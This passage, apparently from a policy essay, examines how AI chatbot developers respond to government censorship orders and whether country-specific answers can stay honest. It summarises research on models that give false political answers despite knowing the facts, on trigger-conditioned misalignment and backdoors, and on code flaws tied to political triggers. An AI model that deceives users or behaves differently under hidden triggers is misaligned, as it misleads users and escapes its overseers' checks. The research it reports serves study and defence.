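If the developer contests the order, the model stays as it is during the dispute and the person in Bangkok gets the flyer. The developer can ask for the demand in writing, comply with only part of it, or appeal to a Thai court. It may have to pay legal fees and fines, and any employees it has in Thailand could be at risk.

A company with no staff or assets in the country can more easily ignore the order, but the results are unpredictable. Turkey did not enforce its order against Grok's account, while Brazil blocked all of X because the company had no legal representative there. Thailand would have more to lose by blocking a chatbot with many Thai users, though a government that jails people for insulting its king might block it anyway.

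This is the only option that gives the person in Bangkok the flyer, but it is also the most dangerous one for them if the chatbot adds no warning. The operator may keep a record of the conversation, and the police could demand it. Defending users' right to criticise the king does not help them if the developer then hands over their chat logs.

Companies can also resist privately. Trump told a rally in October 2026 that he had spoken to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about renaming the Atlantic Ocean, and that Pichai replied, "Please don't ask us to do that." Molloy notes that Google has not confirmed the call. Google had already adopted two of Trump's names, "Gulf of America" and "Lake America", for American users of Google Maps, saying it follows the federal database of place names. If Trump's account is true, Pichai's private objection worked, but the public knows about it only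 because Trump described it at the rally.

The clearest way for a developer to refuse a government's demands is to leave the country. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010 and sent its users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 over a privacy dispute. When a service is withdrawn, users see a message that it is unavailable, so they don't mistake a censored answer for the truth.

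If the developer leaves Thailand, everyone there loses help with homework, code and medical questions because of a few requests about the king, and may move to a rival that accepts the order. People can still reach the model through VPNs, or through apps built on it unless the developer cuts off those businesses too. A developer of open-weight models can't really leave, because anybody in Thailand can keep running the copies they have. Leaving seems justified mainly when staying would mean telling lies or helping the police to find critics, and much less so when a narrow filter with an honest notice would satisfy the order.

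### Political balance and government demands

Much of what developers publish about politics concerns fairness between opposing views. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and repeats this aim in its app's system prompt. It tests each model before launch for signs of bias, such as a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%.

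Anthropic also treats requests for campaign material as legitimate. It tested two models on 300 legitimate election prompts, including requests for campaign content, and 300 harmful ones, such as attempts to generate misinformation. Both models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time.

The person in Brisbane can't learn much about the flyer from these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused it every time, had scored 95% for even-handedness in Anthropic's November 2025 test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Both findings can be right, because a model can be fair to the American left and right and still treat the king of Thailand differently from the president of the United States. Anthropic could test for this by running the same prompts with the country changed.

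xAI puts more weight on the user's wishes. The Oversight Board cites its acceptable use policy, which aims to "maximize" user control, and that fits Grok 4 Fast's willingness to write every flyer. Yet xAI, like its main rivals, also tells users not to break local laws. The person in Bangkok might get the flyer from Grok and violate its terms by asking.

The documents contain much less about governments. Anthropic's election update doesn't mention government demands. Google's guidelines for Gemini mention tools for reporting content for legal removal, but not how Google decides whether to comply. OpenAI explains what it will tell users when it applies a local restriction, but its account of localisation doesn't specify when it would refuse to apply one. The Oversight Board says it is unclear how generative AI companies handle conflicts between local law and human rights standards, or which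 principles they use.

### Lessons from search and social media

Search engines and social networks have dealt with such conflicts for two decades, and the Board wants AI companies to learn from them. Some of their methods are hard to apply to a chatbot because they depend on having a fixed item to remove.

If Thailand objects to a Facebook post, Meta's lawyers can read the post and geoblock it, which hides it only in Thailand. A chatbot developer has to write a rule in advance, for answers the model hasn't written yet. Only public chatbot replies, such as Grok's on X, can be hidden one at a time.

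Notices to users are easier to copy. In 2024, Meta followed the Board's advice and began telling users more specifically why it had removed content, including whether a government had asked it to. A chatbot's operator can do the same when a filter blocks an answer, because it knows which rule the filter applied. When the model declines because of its training, the operator usually has no specific rule to cite.

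Google, Meta and X publish reports on the removal requests they receive from governments. A chatbot developer could count the orders it receives, but the total would be a poor measure of their effect, since one order about a country's king might cause ten refusals or ten million. Publishing the wording of each rule and how often it blocked an answer would be more informative. The developer could also publish answers to a fixed set of questions from before and after each rule took effect.

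These counts can also miss some government requests. Governments often report posts to Meta for breaking Meta's own rules rather than national law, and the Board has asked Meta to publish separate figures for the two kinds of request. Thailand could complain that the flyer breaks a developer's policy on harassment. If the developer agreed and retrained the model, people in Berlin could no longer get the flyer either, and no report of legal orders would include the complaint.

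The procedures that best apply to chatbots come from the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its guidelines call for member companies to request written demands that state a legal basis, interpret those demands narrowly and challenge them where appropriate. These steps deal with the demand itself, so they work whether or not there is a post to remove. A chatbot developer that interpreted a Thai order narrowly would filter answers for users in Thailand rather than change the model's weights.

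### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Board asks AI companies to do five things:

- Publish a policy on how they respond to government demands that conflict with international human rights law.
- Disclose and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to the period after release.
- Tell users when a law, a company policy, or formal or informal government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer, and name the country and the restriction.
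- Look for restrictions that models have learned unintentionally, report them and correct them.
- Explain their approach to businesses and governments that build on their models, in standard documents such as model cards, which describe a model's design, tests and limits.

A published policy would have few drawbacks. Companies may worry that it would show governments how much pressure to apply, but an employee under pressure in Bangkok, for example, could cite it.

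Disclosure is harder because a government can forbid a company to reveal an order, and informal pressure may be a phone call that leaves no record. A company that publicises the call may also suffer for it. Delayed reports that give totals by country would reduce that risk but not remove it. Keeping the records shouldn't be a great burden for large American developers, since federal agencies can already ask their suppliers about changes made for other governments.

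The proposal on notices would require more than a developer can honestly provide. In the example above, about 500 people a day would be told that Thai law had blocked their request when the request was lawful. The word "influenced" is also too broad, because state media in the training data may slightly influence millions of answers. A more workable rule would require a notice whenever a specific legal filter stops or changes an answer. The notice should state that the filter may be wrong and include a way to report mistakes.

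Testing for unintended restrictions is probably the most useful recommendation. *An Export We Don't Want*, by Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, suggests that inadequate checks could explain many of the study's results without any deliberate censorship. The study was small enough for any large developer to repeat. Such tests don't reveal why answers differ, but a developer can correct an unjustified refusal without knowing its cause. The developer still has to decide which differences to keep. For example, a warning about prison belongs in an answer to a user in Bangkok, and training the model to treat every country identically might remove it.

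The advice about businesses that rent models may not reach the people it should protect, since few users of a writing app will read a model card. OpenAI encourages these businesses to follow its transparency commitments but does not require them to. A developer could require them by contract to pass on legal notices, at least for apps that answer the public.

The Board cannot enforce any of this because its binding decisions cover only content on Meta's platforms. Its money comes from a trust that Meta funded. Suzor also wants independent experts to assess the models continuously. Anthropic is already working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression. One of them is the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The reviewers could ask the models for the same flyer against leaders in different countries, and send the requests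 from different places.

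## Can a model behave differently by country and still hold one set of values?

Several of a developer's options involve giving people in different countries different answers to the same question. The model could still hold one set of values. A doctor who warns a patient in Lagos about malaria, but not a patient in Oslo, cares equally about the health of both. The answers become hard to reconcile if either person would probably feel deceived on seeing the other's answer, even after the developer explained the difference.

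### Facts, permissions and assertions

Answers can vary by country in fact, in permission or in assertion.

- Fact: somebody asks whether they could go to prison for insulting their president. The correct answer is yes in Turkey and no in the United States.
- Permission: somebody asks for a rude poem about the president. The model writes it in one country and declines in another.
- Assertion: somebody asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989. In one country the model says that soldiers killed large numbers of unarmed people, and in another it says that they killed only armed rioters.

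A model can honestly give different answers in different countries when the facts differ, and ignoring those differences causes mistakes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume* (2026) examines whether models rely on American institutions, another country's institutions, or general principles when a question doesn't specify a country. Advice based on American law is useless to a German tenant, even if the model gives everyone the same advice.

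A model that refuses to answer withholds help but says nothing false about the president. The refusal becomes misleading if the model gives an untrue reason for it, such as that it has no information on the subject.

Assertion is the hardest to reconcile with honesty, because the two accounts of 1989 cannot both be true. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, define a related kind of dishonesty. Let *b* be what a model believes about a factual question *x*, and suppose it answers *b* when nothing pushes it either way. The model is dishonest under pressure if

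*M*(*x*) = *b*, but *M*(*x* under pressure) ≠ *b*.

The same definition works for location if "under pressure" becomes "asked from Beijing". It must be narrowed to second answers that contradict *b*, because a refusal differs from *b* without contradicting it.

Doubts about whether a model believes anything do little to excuse the developer, because its staff have built a product that tells some customers what the staff know to be false.

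There is also good evidence that models can give false political answers despite having learned the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The models often answered falsely but occasionally gave the correct facts. When the researchers asked them to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. The study doesn't measure how often Qwen misleads ordinary users, because the researchers chose questions the models tended to get wrong.

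A model under pressure to refuse less can start asserting a government's position instead. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested models on pointed questions about Chinese politics, each matched with a similar question about another country. Over three generations of one Chinese model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the answers reached the top of his scale for following the Communist Party's narrative. The scores are rough because they come from a single AI judge, but anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended.

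Omission makes permission and assertion harder to tell apart. A model that says only that the government restored order in June 1989 has said nothing false, but a reader who knows nothing else will get a false picture. Such an answer should be treated as assertion unless the model also says that it has left something out.

### Four positions

One view is that a company should obey every law of a country where it operates, because nobody elected the company and it has no obvious authority to overrule a parliament or a court. OpenAI makes a related point about instructions in general, saying that if its models chose which ones to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

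A government's power to make laws for its country doesn't obviously include the power to make a foreign company deceive the people who live there, and in a dictatorship those people had no say in the law. A fully obedient developer may even suppress more than the state would. Authoritarian governments often tolerate some criticism because it helps them find corrupt officials and failing policies. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can reproduce the state's list of sensitive subjects without the judgment the state uses to decide what to allow.

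A developer could instead obey only the laws that meet international human rights standards, chiefly the Article 19 test. The main attraction is that governments agreed to these standards, so the company isn't just imposing its own morality. For the same reason, Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, use human rights to identify clear misuse of a model, noting that virtually every state is formally committed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

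The problem is who applies the standards. For Turkey's law on insulting the president, a developer can cite a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights. Thailand is outside that court's jurisdiction, so the developer's own lawyers would have to judge Thai law, and they would have a commercial reason to find that the laws of large markets meet the standards.

The idea of reflecting local values comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models represent the range of values people hold instead of the values of the few people who rated the training examples. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions. A model can set out the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular view when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population.

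The best argument for letting a model behave differently by country is that no model starts out neutral. Ball and Hackemann note that models have marginalised some groups because their training data failed to represent diverse populations. On questions such as whether adult children should live with their parents, a single global answer would probably reflect the habits of one or two rich countries.

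Politics is a harder case because a government can present its own views as the country's. The Emirati government's reported hopes for its own version of ChatGPT, for example, are little evidence of what residents believe. Surveys may not help, since people under repression often hide what they think. A false account of a country's history is also still false even if nearly everybody there believes it. A model can avoid most of these problems by setting out the range of reasonable views, but it can do that in the same way everywhere, so this approach gives no reason for political answers to vary by country.

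The last position is to give one answer everywhere, except where the facts differ. This is the easiest to check, since anyone with a VPN can compare answers, and no government can get its own version of history. But the developer still has to choose the answer, and may choose a bad one. It could be consistent by applying the strictest government's rules to everybody, as Ball and Hackemann fear some may. If it chose a freer answer, some states would block the model, leaving people there with a chatbot that the state controls.

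### Three laws

Specific laws make the positions easier to compare. France bans Holocaust denial, and Turkey bans insulting the president. A hypothetical third state requires chatbots to say that its army killed no civilians in a town where good independent evidence shows it massacred hundreds.

| Position | Ban on Holocaust denial | Ban on insulting the president | Required account of the massacre |
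|---|---|---|---|
| Obey all local law | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Obey law that meets human rights standards | Probably obey | Disobey | Disobey |
| Reflect local values | Obey, if the public supports the ban | Depends on whose values count | Obey, if most people believe the account |
| One answer everywhere | Accurate answers comply anyway | Write the poem for everybody or for nobody | Tell everybody the same account, ideally the true one |

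A policy of obeying all local law treats these laws alike. Reflecting local values can distinguish between them, but it depends on public opinion, which the invented state may have shaped by controlling schools and newspapers. The human rights position distinguishes between them most clearly. A Turkish official could reasonably suspect that this position is just a way to approve of European laws and reject other countries' laws, so it matters whether the distinction rests on a principle.

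One possible principle is that a state may forbid a statement but may not require a false one. A model can comply with the French ban by staying silent, whereas it can comply with the massacre law only by lying. A developer could refuse to obey any law that dictates an answer, without having to decide what happened in the town. But this principle would also allow Turkey's law, which is a ban, and a ban on all mention of the massacre.

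The French ban on Holocaust denial differs from a ban on mentioning the massacre because overwhelming evidence refutes Holocaust denial, while in the invented case the evidence supports what the state wants to hide. Every censor claims to be protecting the truth, but a developer can check that claim against the evidence. It claims no new authority by doing so, because it already has to decide what its model says about history, whether or not any law applies. This argument works only for well-documented events. Where historians disagree, it can't justify a law that bans one side.

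A test of truth doesn't work for Turkey's law against insulting the president, because a rude poem is neither true nor false. The relevant difference between this law and France's ban on Holocaust denial is whom each protects, and from what. The French ban helps protect a minority from hatred, which is why the UN Human Rights Committee accepted Robert Faurisson's conviction. The Turkish law protects a president, who has far more power to answer back than a minority does and whom voters need to be able to criticise.

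This last principle is the weakest. Turkey can argue that insults to Atatürk or the Prophet hurt ordinary people too, and the UN committee's general objection to laws about history still applies. A developer could respect both of the committee's views by having its model decline to write denial likely to stir up hatred but help a teacher rebut it.

A developer can therefore accept the French ban, at least in part, and reject the other two laws without making an arbitrary exception. To do so, it needs more than one principle and has to judge the evidence and who needs protection. People who think a company should never overrule a state on such grounds have to accept that its chatbot will sometimes lie about a massacre.

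### The censor's toolkit

All four positions depend on a developer being able to make its model follow whichever rule it chooses. Ball and Hackemann argue that this ability is dangerous because censors can also use methods invented to make models safe. In July 2026, their paper won a position paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

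In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles. The model criticises its own draft answers against the list and revises them, and the developer trains it on the resulting preferences. The procedure doesn't check whether the principles are good, so it would work the same way if the developer replaced a principle about avoiding violence with one about never questioning the ruling party.

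Ball and Hackemann cite examples from each stage of development, mostly from press reports:

- Training data: China blocked Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data, in 2023. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, was also building a "mainstream values corpus" of text that leaders consider safe for training.
- Post-training: developers in China prepare the must-refuse questions that the regulator requires.
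- Use: *Financial Times* journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed.

These examples show fairly well that governments and owners already use such methods for political ends. They show less well that safety research made this possible, since keyword lists are much older than chatbots and anyone who runs a model can edit its system prompt. The argument is more convincing about the future, because a precise filter could block only criticism without many users noticing, whereas a crude one that blocks the word "Xinjiang" annoys users.

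The paper proposes that developers open their training methods and data to independent auditors, that researchers build censorship tests covering many countries, that governments prevent monopolies, and that schools teach people how chatbots can manipulate them. It also asks researchers to be more open about how others could misuse their work. Ball and Hackemann concede that disclosure rules don't work when the state is the censor, so they want tests that don't need the developer's help. Frank's results suggest that such tests should score the content of answers as well as count refusals. Competition is also limited as a remedy, because a country can keep rival answers out by blocking foreign models.

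The paper doesn't seem to have drawn a detailed published reply, but it discusses two opposing views. One is that alignment research should stop. On this view, nobody asks Microsoft to check what people write in Word, and tricks that get around a model's restrictions could serve as "freedom insurance", much as VPNs do. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unaligned models can help criminals and have reportedly contributed to suicides. The tricks would also be unreliable protection, since most users don't know them, and those who do can use them to get help with a bomb as easily as with a banned book.

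One objection is that the risk is exaggerated, because governments can simply ban models and democracies have courts to prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann answer that many countries lack such laws or the means to enforce them. A ban also serves a censor less well than slanted answers do, because people are more likely to notice a missing chatbot than a slanted answer.

### Can dishonesty stay in one country?

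A developer that accepted the massacre law might try to confine the damage by training its model to give the false account only to users in that country. No one seems to have published a test of whether training a model to be less candid in one country affects its honesty on other subjects. Researchers have run similar experiments with triggers other than country, and the results are not reassuring.

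In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the closest of these studies, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then behaved well on ordinary questions and matched the original model's score on a standard truthfulness test. But when a question involved the sea, it sometimes gave harmful answers unrelated to recipes. It did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Both rates were zero when the prompts left out the sea.

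If location has the same effect as fish, a model trained to lie about one massacre to users in one country might also become less trustworthy there on medicine or money. Neither users elsewhere nor a developer running its tests from California would notice.

It is also hard to control what triggers a trained behavior. In another of these experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the models later claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. By analogy, a model trained to mislead users in one country might also mislead a user elsewhere who mentions that country.

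Other studies found that training a model on a narrow subject also changed how it behaved on unrelated ones. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into ordinary training data, making up 1% of the total. One small model's score on an honesty test fell by 25%, while another model's fell by only 8%. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues taught a model outdated names for birds, after which it sometimes behaved as if it were living in the 19th century.

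Even factually defensible training text can shift a model's political views on topics the text doesn't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on defensible answers about economics that leaned left or right, and its views on criminal justice and the environment moved in the same direction. A developer who gives a national version a mild, technically accurate slant could therefore change more than intended.

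One test of a real product used places as triggers. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write computer code and added irrelevant details about the customer. The code had serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% when the request said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It chose the Tibet example from 121 wordings, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

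The experiments mostly trained models to give harmful or false answers, so their results apply more to rules about what a model must assert than to rules about what it may discuss. A model that learns to decline openly is not learning to deceive, so there is less reason to expect it to become dishonest about unrelated subjects such as medicine. A developer can avoid most of the risk by applying a local rule through a separate filter, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

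### Refusing openly

Open refusal is the most promising compromise between obeying a law and being honest. The model declines to answer, and the user sees a notice that a law restricts the answer. OpenAI has promised such notices in ChatGPT. Everything the model says can still be true, and the user learns that there is more to find elsewhere. A user in another country could read the same notice and see that nobody had lied.

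The user still doesn't get the information, which is a serious loss if every other source is censored too. A badly worded notice can also do harm. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. If the law covers only promotion, the question may be legal, and the message would frighten someone who had done nothing wrong. It would be better for the notice to say that the law restricts the answer. The operator should also write the notice rather than leave it to the model, because models' explanations for refusing are unreliable.

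Openness can help even when the law requires a chatbot to give the government's account. OpenAI has also promised to identify any information it adds. A chatbot in the invented state could quote the government's version and say that the law requires it to do so. It would then be truthfully reporting what the government claims instead of asserting something false. A state that wants people to believe its account would probably object.

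A government might also forbid the model from telling users that the law restricts its answer. The model can still decline without giving a reason. This is not a lie, but users can no longer tell whether the cause is a legal restriction, a safety rule or a fault. The developer can reduce the confusion by announcing in every country that it sometimes receives orders it may not disclose, and that an unexplained refusal may result from one.

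If the state demands that the chatbot deny the restriction or invent another reason for not answering, the model's behavior would no longer differ between countries only in what it is allowed to say. It would have to lie about why it won't answer. The developer would have as much reason to reject that demand as a demand for the false account of the massacre, even if that means leaving the country.

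OpenAI's commitments don't make clear what it would do if notices were banned. It promises notices without listing any exceptions, but a company could read the Model Spec's exception for legal compliance as applying to notices too.
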